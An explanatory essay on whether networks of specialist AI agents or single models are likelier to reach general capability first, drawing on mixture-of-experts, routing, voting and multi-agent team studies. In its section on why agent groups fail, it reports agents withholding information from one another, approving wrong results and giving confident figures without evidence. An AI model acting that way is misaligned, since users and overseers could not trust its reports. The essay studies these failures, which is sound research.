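Researchers have mostly found that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't specialize in subjects such as physics or French, despite their name. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) compared the experts that handled text on different topics and reported no obvious pattern, apart from a slight difference on one collection of mathematics. In *OpenMoE* (2024), the gate sent a given token to the same expert whatever the context. For example, "will" and "would" both went to expert 31. These preferences formed very early in training and did not change even when the developers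 cut the share of code in the training data from about 52% to 20%.

Newer studies find more meaningful specialization, but still not by subject. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to label hundreds of experts and found that they had narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, looked for subject specialists in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each expert in one late layer, they took the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the gate would choose it, and sorted those features by meaning into about 50 clusters. A subject specialist's features would all fall into one cluster. The average expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters, compared with 16.6 under random assignment, so experts had some coherence but covered a range of small, unrelated topics. Lasy and colleagues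 think this is efficient, because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. Their count depends on automatic descriptions of the features, so the exact figure is less important than the fact that it is well above one.

Experts do sometimes specialize by subject. In a small model with an unusual routing method, described in *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), one expert handled 78% of the code tokens and 65% of the mathematics tokens. Developers can also assign subjects to experts. *DEMix Layers* (2021) sent every training document to an expert according to the document's domain label. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that experts tend to group by topic when the gate makes one choice for a whole input instead of one per token.

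Wang and colleagues got a similar grouping without labels by making all the tokens in a document draw on a shared pool of experts. They then deleted all but the experts most relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts left, a standard model lost about 10 percentage points on subject tests and theirs lost about 1. With an eighth left, the losses were 15 and 3. Their complete model roughly matched the standard one, though it did a little worse on school mathematics problems (12.0 against 13.9). Training can thus make parts of one model nearly usable by themselves. In a standard model, a few experts lose too much accuracy without the rest to be a good substitute for a specialist agent.

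### Routers, sub-agents and owners

A model router chooses among whole models, much as the gate in a mixture-of-experts model chooses among parts of one model. The router estimates which model will handle a request well enough at the lowest price. It chooses once per request, whereas the gate chooses for every token in every layer. The router's models can come from different companies, and developers can finish training them before anyone builds the router.

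A plain router sends each question to one model, which answers it alone. A collection with a chemistry model and a law model covers more subjects than either model does, but the router sends a patent dispute that needs both to only one of them.

An orchestrator with sub-agents can combine abilities within a task. It can have a chemistry agent check whether two compounds are equivalent, have a law agent summarize the precedents on equivalence, and then write an opinion. Each sub-agent runs its own loop, perhaps for hours, and returns a result in words. The agents need not be specialists. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites an Anthropic project in which sixteen parallel instances of Claude built a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions.

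Agents can also be separated by ownership. If the law agent belongs to a law firm, the firm can raise its price, replace the underlying model overnight or refuse the job. The chemistry agent's owner may never see the law firm's files. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has a research preview called Claw Groups for coordinating agents across vendors. Zhang treats the company's published figures on its agent systems as reported and not independently verified.

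### Simon's test for where one part ends

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed a general way to find the parts of a complicated system. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are "weak, but not negligible" compared with the interactions inside them.

Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon described the heat flow between cubicles i and j with a coefficient r_ij, which is large within a room, small across a wall between rooms, and zero between cubicles that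 share no wall.

He concluded that, in the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way. For example, a room's temperature depends on the overall temperature of the room next door, but hardly at all on that of any particular cubicle there.

Both conclusions apply to AI systems. An expert in a mixture-of-experts layer does one short calculation, and the layer immediately adds the result to those of the other chosen experts. A model with 40 such layers does this 20,000 times to write 500 tokens, so no expert works independently for longer than one calculation. By contrast, a sub-agent may read fifty documents before it returns a paragraph, and the orchestrator needs only that paragraph.

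Simon treated the boundary as a matter of degree. In chemistry, a bond-strength threshold just below that of a covalent bond divides matter into molecules, and a different threshold would divide it into different parts. Similarly, a customer who sends a job to a swarm of agents treats the swarm as one part, while the engineer who runs it treats it as many.

Weak interactions can still have large effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that small differences can grow in non-linear systems, which makes it hard to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. Among agents, for example, the four-word message "delete the old records" may undo a week of other agents' work. An examiner therefore can't rely on counting messages and should also change a part to see what happens to the rest.

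Six tests follow from this idea:

- Separate weights: engineers can change the parameters of one part without changing another's. An expert has some weights of its own but depends on other layers that all the experts share.
- Separate training objectives: each part learned from its own data or rewards. When a single signal trains all the parts, each adapts to the quirks of the others.
- Channel: the parts exchange words, files or other messages that an outsider could produce. Activations, the internal numbers of a neural network, usually make sense only to the network that learned with them.
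- Separate memory: a part holds information that the others get only if it sends it.
- Separate owners: different people can alter, withdraw or charge for different parts.
- Replaceability: someone can swap a part for another of similar ability, without retraining the rest, and the results barely change.

Whether parts can be replaced is the strongest evidence for telling a network of agents from a single model, because testing it requires intervening on the system. Ownership is weak evidence of what the system can do, but it determines who can inspect and correct it.

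### Six systems compared

A multi-vendor pipeline is a planned sequence of steps that uses several companies' models, for example one to transcribe a customer's call, another to translate it and a third to draft a reply. In an open agent marketplace, anyone can offer an agent and other agents can hire it.

| System | Separate weights | Separate objectives | Channel | Separate memory | Separate owners | Replaceable parts |
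|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model | Partly | No | Activations | No | No | Rarely |
| Model router | Yes | Usually | Text | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| Generalist with tools | One model only | Tools come from elsewhere | Text and data | In files and databases | Often, for tools | Tools only |
| Swarm of copies | No | No | Text | Yes | No | Yes, by another copy |
| Multi-vendor pipeline | Usually | Usually | Text and data | Yes | Yes | Usually |
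| Open agent marketplace | Varies | Varies | Text and payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mixture-of-experts model is one model by nearly every test. A generalist with a calculator and a search engine is one agent, since neither tool could take over its reasoning. The system becomes a network if a tool is itself a capable model. For example, a generalist that sends every recording to another company's speech model is a small network of specialists, even if the generalist's developer calls the speech model a tool.

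The entries for the marketplace depend on which models the sellers use. Ten agents with names such as "tax adviser" and "contract reviewer" may all call the same frontier model with different instructions. They would then have different owners, and perhaps different private records, but the same underlying abilities. An examiner would have to find out which model each agent runs on before calling the marketplace a network of specialists, and sellers may not want to reveal this.

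### A debate inside one model

Reasoning models are harder to classify because of the "society of thought", the internal debate that Evans and colleagues cite as evidence that intelligence is social. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind this idea.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models. The most useful comparisons were with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which share their origins with R1 and QwQ respectively. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four behaviours in each written chain of reasoning: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, setting views in conflict, and reconciling them.

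After adjustment for the problem and the length of the text, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain a question and answer, 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective, and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. The corresponding differences between QwQ and its counterpart were 46, 38 and 34 points. R1 showed these behaviours more often on harder problems.

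Gemini also identified distinct "voices", such as a sceptical checker and a colleague who recalls similar cases. To test whether it could do this reliably, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. Gemini can evidently tell speakers apart when there are several, but this doesn't establish that a chain of reasoning has more than one, because a person checking her own sums also writes "wait, that can't be right."

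The researchers then tested interventions on smaller models. In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate it), they found an internal feature that became active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. Amplifying this feature while the model attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target, raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing it lowered accuracy only to 23.8%.

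This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that conversation itself causes the gain. Amplifying a randomly chosen conversational feature helped only about 4 points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one. Amplifying the surprise feature also led the model to check its results about six more times per problem, and extra checking would help a single reasoner too. Kim and colleagues estimate that such strategies explain only part of the gain, but their estimate covers only the strategies they measured.

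In another experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more frequent in its output although nothing rewarded them directly. The researchers also prepared versions of the model with example dialogues or with monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps, the dialogue version had reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. In a small Llama model the gap was larger, 40% against 18% after 150 steps. The unprepared Qwen model eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly sped up learning.

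Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. By the tests for what counts as a group, it is fairly clearly a single generalist. The voices share the same weights, training objective and owner. Each new word depends on the same text, so no voice has a private memory. Nobody can replace one voice, such as the sceptic, with a better one.

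Debates among separate agents differ from debate simulated within one model, and *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) discusses the two separately. But even separate agents are seldom specialists in these debates. According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), the standard arrangement uses several instances of the same agent, which revise their answers under an identical prompt. Researchers who want variety usually write personas into the instructions. Telling an instance that it is a tax lawyer may change what it looks for, but it doesn't add any knowledge of tax law that the model lacks.

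### What the classification changes

If a mixture-of-experts model becomes generally capable before any group of agents does, general AI will have emerged first in a single model, even if that model contains ten thousand experts.

If many copies of one model achieved general AI together, that would be evidence that it can emerge from a collective, but not that it can emerge from specialists. The copies may divide the work by subject, but any of them could have done any part of it. Giving one copy access to a bank account and another access to a laboratory would give them different permissions but leave their skills the same.

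Patchwork AGI can be described as a system that covers more areas than any one of its models, or as one that solves tasks none of them can solve. If ten models each reach an adult's level in one area and fail elsewhere, a perfect router over them would pass examinations in all ten areas, which no single model could do. But it would not solve any individual task that all ten models fail, and Tomašev and colleagues' criterion requires solving such tasks. The requirement to pass tasks that combine several areas therefore rules out the router.

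The classification also affects who can test the system. In a multi-vendor pipeline, each vendor can test only its own part, and the buyer has to test the whole. Nobody controls an open marketplace well enough to test either its parts or the whole. But if most of its agents run on a few models, the makers of those models could test much of the marketplace's ability in advance.

### Training a group until it becomes one model

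The boundary between a network of agents and a single model with parts can move. A researcher agent, an analyst agent and an editor agent from three companies might produce market reports together. They communicate in ordinary English, and a buyer can replace the analyst with a rival's product in an afternoon.

Now suppose one laboratory acquires all three and trains them together, rewarding them only for the quality of the finished report. The researcher's notes might shrink to abbreviations that this analyst can interpret, and the editor might check fewer figures because this analyst rarely gets them wrong. The reports improve, but an outside analyst of equal skill would misread the notes, and the editor would miss that analyst's errors.

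An examiner can test whether a system is a network of agents or a single model with parts by replacing one member with an outsider that does equally well alone, then measuring how far the team's score falls. A fall from 80 to 79 would suggest separate agents, while a fall to 45 would suggest parts of one system. The test is fairer if the outsider first gets a short written guide to the team's conventions, as a new employee would.

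Researchers already train agents in groups, and most of the work that Zhang surveys dates from the 18 months before May 2026. Some methods give the whole team a single reward, which makes it hard to tell which agent earned it. If ten agents each receive a point for a correct answer, the one that caught the mistake gets the same signal as the one that did nothing. Another method in the survey trains one language model to play two roles, so the roles share weights as well. Moonshot trained the agent swarm in Kimi K2.5 with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning and reports that the swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents. Zhang found no public information on whether coordination was a training target for OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, so outsiders cannot apply the test of separate objectives to them.

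If a laboratory let the agents exchange activations instead of words, the result would resemble a mixture-of-experts model with very large experts. Developers can also train experts separately on different domains and then merge them into one model, as in FlexOlmo and BTX, two methods that Wang and colleagues describe.

The examiner should therefore classify a group as it was when it first passed the test for general intelligence. If separately trained agents passed in March and a laboratory fused them into one model in June, the network came first. If they passed only after the laboratory had trained them as a unit, the result would be much closer to a single generalist, even if its parts had once been sold separately.

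## Checking what tools and task splitting add

For a group to do what none of its members can do alone, the way they work together must add something. Supporters of the patchwork hypothesis argue that it does. Tools supply skills that a model lacks. Splitting a job shortens each part to a length that a model handles reliably. Checking the parts stops an error in one from spreading to the rest. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a single model in a good harness can often get the same benefits.

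### The arithmetic of long jobs

Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps, each step depends on the one before, and a model gets any one step right 99.9% of the time. The chance that it gets every step right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For a job of 10,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

Tools reduce the number of steps the model can get wrong. If an exact program, such as a calculator or a database query, does 900 of the 1,000 steps, the model does only 100, and the job succeeds about 90% of the time. But a single agent can call the same calculator, so tools give a network an advantage only when their owners restrict who may use them, or when the tool is itself a capable model.

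Splitting a task doesn't by itself improve the odds. If ten agents do 100 steps each, each succeeds about 90% of the time, and the chance that all ten succeed is 37% again. But *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model becomes less reliable as its context fills up with its own earlier output, so an agent with a short part may make fewer errors per step. Splitting also lets someone check each part before the next one starts.

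Suppose a checker that never makes mistakes inspects each of the ten parts, and an agent gets up to three attempts at each part. The whole job then succeeds about 99% of the time and takes about 1,100 steps on average. With the same checker and up to three attempts at the undivided job, the success rate is about 75% and the job takes about 2,000 steps on average, because every failure means starting over. If the checker misses one faulty part in five, the success rate of the divided job drops to about 81%.

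### Voting when nobody can check

Often no checker exists, but an agent can attempt the same step several times and compare the answers. With three attempts and a majority vote, a 99.9% reliable model gets a step wrong only if at least two attempts fail, which happens about 3 times in a million. A 1,000-step job then succeeds 99.7% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues use a more flexible rule. The system keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each attempt is right with probability p, and all the wrong attempts agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the right answer wins is

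P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

and the chance of completing s steps without a mistake is P multiplied by itself s times. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time:

| Lead required (k) | Answers needed per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 2 | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 | About 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

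So tripling the cost makes a hopeless million-step job almost certain to succeed. This improvement depends on two conditions. First, the right answer must be the most common one, or voting makes things worse. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and makes the same error the rest of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time. Second, the errors must be independent. If the wording of a step misleads the model once, it may do so every time.

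### MAKER's million moves

Meyerson and most of his colleagues work at Cognizant AI Lab, part of an IT services company. They tested the voting rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models that wrote out the moves themselves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

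The system, called MAKER, made every move a separate job. An agent received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. Every agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. MAKER accepted an answer once it led by three votes. It threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers had been wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

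The researchers chose the lead of three votes by calculating the smallest lead that gave a 95% chance of a perfect run. By their formula, that lead is enough for any model that errs on fewer than about 1 step in 275.

They estimated the cost as c × s × k / (2p − 1), where c is the price of one answer, plus the cost of the answers they threw away. That comes to a little over 3.1 million answers. Reasoning models cost more, and their error rates on these tiny steps were not much lower. Even a reasoning model that never erred would have cost more overall. They estimated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. Cognizant (2025) likewise reported that small models without reasoning training gave the most reliability per dollar.

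The researchers also argue that jobs should be split as finely as possible, but their formula supports more moderate splitting. For a model that is 99.9% reliable at each step, giving every agent 1,000 moves would cost less than twice as much as giving it one. Giving every agent 10,000 moves would cost roughly 15,000 times as much, because complete sequences of moves would almost never match. Parts need to be short enough for the model to finish them fairly often, but splitting them further helps little unless a long context also makes the model worse at each step.

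Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers published for this move, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook a disk at the bottom for the one on top. It made this mistake in several independent attempts. Such shared errors were rare (two separate runs over 10,000 sampled moves had no errors in common), but a less uniform task could contain many of them.

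Meyerson and colleagues split up the task themselves. They defined a step as one move and gave every agent the strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. A programmer could write that rule in a few lines of code. The researchers acknowledge this and say they wanted to test how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they invent one. They add that models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody provides it.

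MAKER therefore shows that a cheap model can do a very long job reliably once someone has broken it into steps that each have one right answer and that the model usually gets right. It doesn't show that a group of agents can break the job down themselves. The researchers call the result an instance of "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the agents solved a problem a single agent cannot. But that holds only if the single agent has to write out every move without tools, because with a code interpreter it could write a program to print them. MAKER also isn't a network of specialists, because its agents all used the same model and differed only in the position they were given.

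In a smaller experiment, the agents did choose the splits. They broke multiplication problems into simpler ones, voted on the proposed splits, and voted again on the answers. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. There are well-known ways to break down multiplication, so the experiment is only weak evidence that agents could split an unfamiliar job.

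### A proof that specialists must win

In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically, without an experiment, that a system that routes work to specialists is "a geometric necessity" for varied, high-dimensional tasks.

A problem's dimension is roughly the number of separate quantities that its answer depends on. A learner that knows nothing about the problem in advance needs exponentially more examples as the dimension rises. Liao and colleagues assume that real tasks come in K distinct kinds. Each kind has a low dimension, at most d, although the space of all possible inputs has a much higher dimension D. They compare one model, trained on N examples of everything, with K specialists that share the same examples and a router that picks the right specialist:

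error of the single model ≈ N^(−1/D)

error of the routed specialists ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

For example, if D is 10, d is 2, K is 5 and the target error is 0.1, the single model needs about 10 billion examples, while the five specialists need about 2,500 in total.

They also describe an "average trap", in which a model trained on every task at once settles on parameters that compromise between the tasks, so it does somewhat worse at each one than a specialist would.

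The comparison depends on giving the specialists information that the single model lacks. Liao and colleagues assume that each specialist exploits the low dimension d of its own task, while the single model finds no structure and must learn the entire D-dimensional space. But if the tasks have such structure, a large model might discover it in training. Replacing D with d in the single model's formula removes the exponential advantage, and the specialists' error becomes K times the single model's.

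The average trap depends on a similar assumption, that no single set of parameters suits every task. But in the routing proof, Liao and colleagues consider models large enough to fit all their training data, and a model that large may be able to learn a separate solution for each task.

They also group mixture-of-experts models, which the previous section classed as single models, with routed specialists. So even if the proof were right, it would not show that general capability comes first from a network.

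Liao and colleagues' main result assumes almost perfect routing, but they also work out what happens when routing is worse. If the router is a neural network, its error rate rises with the square root of the number of specialists, so four times as many specialists means twice as many wrong choices for the same amount of router training. They assume that the specialists' fields have nothing in common, so with 100 specialists a wrong choice causes 90% of the greatest possible loss. If a router choosing among 100 specialists misdirects 5% of requests, the system loses about 4.5% of the maximum, however well the specialists perform. Real specialists do overlap, since a law model can make some sense of a chemistry question. This reduces the loss, but it also means that much of what a specialist knows is general knowledge, which a single model needs to learn only once.

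Liao and colleagues say that total error is U-shaped in the number of agents, K, and lowest somewhere between one agent and very many, but their formula doesn't quite support this. The term that should represent the benefit of specialization, K × C / N^(1/d), where C is a constant, grows with K unless adding specialists also lowers d. As written, the formula gives the smallest total error with one agent.

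They then extend the argument to agents that pass results to one another in a network without loops. They conclude that the specialists' advantage holds as long as C(G), which adds up how strongly each agent's errors affect the final result, is finite. This is a weak condition. If each agent in a chain of ten doubles the error it receives, the first agent's error is 512 times as large by the end, but C(G) is still finite. The useful part of the analysis is its design advice that a link after a long chain should shrink errors, as a critic or a vote does. MAKER's results support that advice.

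In response to evidence that groups of agents often fail, they blame poor design and dismiss most current systems as "static pipeline decompositions based on human priors". That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on bad design.

Even without the strong assumptions, specialists can beat a generalist if a job has different kinds of parts, something can tell the parts apart, and the generalist is mediocre at some of them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) illustrates this with an economic model. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding score a and average writing score b, 2 / (1/a + 1/b), which is low if either average is low. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages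 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5.

A generalist that scores 4 at both skills would beat either specialist alone but lose to the mixed firm. A generalist that scores 6 at both would beat the firm. So complementary specialists can reach a given level first, but their advantage disappears if the generalist improves enough.

### What controlled comparisons found

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving every arrangement the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. (This is a different group from the one that studied debates inside reasoning models.) In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs. A centralized team has an orchestrator, a decentralized team has agents that debate with one another, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with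 some direct discussion.

They ran these five arrangements on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first four benchmarks gave 180 configurations, and two more benchmarks in the revised paper bring the total to 260 configurations. The table gives single agents' average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
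|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (work of a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

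On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied by task. In the finance tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent asked to make a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could see both at once, and only the third agent did necessary work.

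Sequential work can sometimes be split among agents. Splitting worked on the Towers of Hanoi, which is just as sequential as crafting. MAKER's agents took turns doing whole steps and received the complete position each time, and the system made several attempts at each step. The PlanCraft teams divided a few easy steps among roles and then had to use part of a fixed budget for messages.

The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, which leaves a team little for work after its members have talked. The experiment also can't show whether groups do better on jobs too long for one agent's context window, as Tomašev and colleagues expect. The researchers ran only 20 tasks per configuration on the software and command-line benchmarks, so each score could be off by about 20 percentage points either way.

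Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. The larger figure is an estimate, taken from records of the agents' work, of how much extra work the independent teams' coordination failures caused. People often misread it as meaning that these teams failed 17 times as often, but they failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Across the six benchmarks, single agents failed about 53% of tasks and independent teams about 63%. The independent teams didn't vote, since the final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The figure is therefore evidence about teams without checks, not evidence against MAKER's method. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 23% fewer factual errors than single agents.

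The same study found that teams mostly stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks by itself. This rule correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Workbench is an exception, because single agents solved 63% of its tasks and debating teams still did slightly better. Once the analysis allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark, it no longer firmly established how the effect of team size varies with single-agent success. If the rule holds, teams will be useful on fewer tasks as single models improve.

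These experiments barely test specialists, because most teams used one model throughout. In 13 further trials on web browsing, the researchers mixed stronger and weaker models. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than teams made up only of the stronger model, and decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points higher. But a stronger and a weaker general model don't complement each other the way a coder and a writer do. Kim and colleagues leave teams of models trained for different fields to future work.

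### Why groups of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied how multi-agent systems fail. Annotators read records of these systems at work and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme known as MAST. Kim and colleagues cite high agreement between the people applying it (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated records from seven frameworks for building teams of agents.

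*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares for the three groups of failures:

- Specification problems made up 42%. For example, an agent ignores the instructions or repeats steps it has already done.
- Misalignment between agents made up 37%. For example, an agent does not ask for clarification, withholds information or ignores what another agent told it.
- Verification problems made up 21%. For example, an agent stops too early, or approves a wrong result.

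The misalignment group is the only one specific to teams, though it includes some failures that a lone agent can also have, such as drifting away from the task. The figures are shares of the failures that the annotators found, so they don't measure how many tasks failed because of each type.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents working in sequence to settle on a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, a correct minority view disappeared when the agents criticized one another's answers. Voting would not have helped there, because the agents were no longer independent.

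Imas and colleagues cite failure rates of 41% to 87% from the research by Cemri and colleagues. Those rates don't show that single agents would have done better, and the single agents in the study by Kim and colleagues also failed more than half the time. The research by Cemri and colleagues is more useful for its attempt to reduce the failures. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version, covering five frameworks and 150 tasks, in which the researchers tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but neither was enough. They also predicted that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", arguing that even a company of capable people fails if it is badly organized.

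The systems in that research shared an orchestrator and a workspace, unlike an open network of agents with different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep their information private and finds a different set of failures. These agents have no shared conversation to lose, but one may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may find it only if someone worded a description the right way. For the patchwork hypothesis, these discovery failures matter more than the original 14, since a network can use a specialist's skill only if other agents can find it.

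### What researchers have repeated on 2026 models

The detailed figures all come from older models. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, and the newest of the nine models in the main comparison by Kim and colleagues were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. They report in their revised paper that the relative merits of the team structures stayed the same on frontier models outside the original set, but this doesn't establish that the 81% gain or the 70% loss would be the same size today. In October 2026, Imas and colleagues still relied on the 2025 figures for how badly teams perform.

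*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 model, and compares it with smaller models from the same company. The study starts with a single agent and adds two agents and two rounds of feedback at each stage. But it covers only command-line tasks, on which Kim and colleagues found that the best teams performed about the same as single agents, so its results can't show whether the large effects on finance and planning persist.

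Some newer evidence suggests that coordination is still hard. Imas and colleagues relay an account by OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems. Agents trained as a team easily ended up each working alone instead of dividing the labour. The prediction that better models won't fix the failures of teams has held up so far, but no one has yet tested it by repeating the 2025 studies in full on the best current models.

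### A checklist for splitting a job

The experiments suggest three checks to make before splitting a job among agents. A job that passes them may still not need specialists, because copies of one model can often do all the parts.

1. Independent parts. Could people in separate rooms do the parts in any order and combine them at the end? Research on a company's news, filings and operations passes. Crafting in Minecraft fails, because each move changes what is available for the next. A job that fails can still be split into consecutive stages if it passes the other two checks, but the stages must run one after another, so the split saves no time.

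2. Checkable parts. Can someone tell a wrong part from a right one for less than the cost of doing it again? Software with good tests passes, and so does a column of figures with a known total. If there is no such check, run one part several times and compare the results. Voting works if most attempts agree on the right answer and the wrong ones differ or are rare. It doesn't work for a strategy memo, where no two attempts match, or for a step that misleads the model the same way each time.

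3. Little shared context. Write the note that an agent would need in order to do one part without seeing the rest. MAKER's note had a strategy, the last move and the position of 20 disks. If the note for a part has to include most of the job, such as every earlier decision about a building's design, one agent should keep the job.

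## Checking whether the coordinator must be generally intelligent

Whoever applies that checklist has to understand the job first. In the MAKER experiment, the researchers did this themselves when they defined a step and wrote out the strategy. A general network would have to do it for every job it received, including kinds it had not seen before.

### The objection

A generally capable network has to accept any task that people routinely do. Some part of it, the orchestrator, must work out what the person wants, divide the work, choose an agent for each part and decide whether the results are good enough. This takes some grasp of inheritance law when the question is about an inheritance, and some grasp of roofs when a roof is leaking. An orchestrator that can do this for every request understands every field, which is close to what people mean by general intelligence. On this argument, the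 network can't be general until its orchestrator is, so it would already contain the AGI it was supposed to precede, and the specialists would only be its tools.

The objection is harder to escape when the orchestrator must judge the results. An orchestrator that always recognized a sound contract could, in principle, write one by generating drafts until one passed. In practice there are far too many possible drafts for this to work, so recognizing good work takes less ability than producing it. A theatre director, for example, can see that a stage set is wrong without being able to build a better one.

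The objection also assumes that an agent that understands something about every field must be generally intelligent. An orchestrator might know enough about everything to tell a tax question from a plumbing question, and still fall far below a well-educated adult in most domains. A network run by such an orchestrator would still be a patchwork AGI, because no member would be generally capable alone. It therefore matters how weak an orchestrator can be before the network stops working, and whether it can have no ability at all in some fields or needs at least a little in every field.

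### Six jobs inside orchestration

Suppose the owner of a cheese company asks a network, "Should we stop selling to Japan?" The coordinator has six jobs, and a narrow system could do some of them much more easily than others.

| Job | In the cheese company's case | When a narrow system can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Finding out whether the owner cares more about this year's profit or about staying in the market | Requests arrive on a form with fixed choices |
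| Splitting | Separating shipping costs, demand, import rules and currency risk | The job is a familiar kind with a ready template |
| Routing | Sending the import rules to the agent that knows Japanese food law | Each agent's abilities are on record |
| Monitoring | Noticing that an agent is studying supermarkets when the company sells to restaurants | Only delays, costs and crashes matter |
| Checking | Seeing that the shipping costs leave out refrigeration | The part has a test, a known total or one right answer |
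| Combining | Weighing a loss now against a forecast of higher demand | A formula can merge the results |

Routing is the coordinator's easiest job to give to a narrow system, because it mostly depends on facts about the agents. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well language models orchestrate swarms, provides some evidence of this. It gave orchestrators three kinds of written experience: descriptions of what each worker model does well, templates for organizing the work, and detailed tips for doing it. Removing any of the three lowered performance on four tasks, and removing the worker descriptions lowered it most on average. A simple router could use such descriptions too, if someone has written them accurately.

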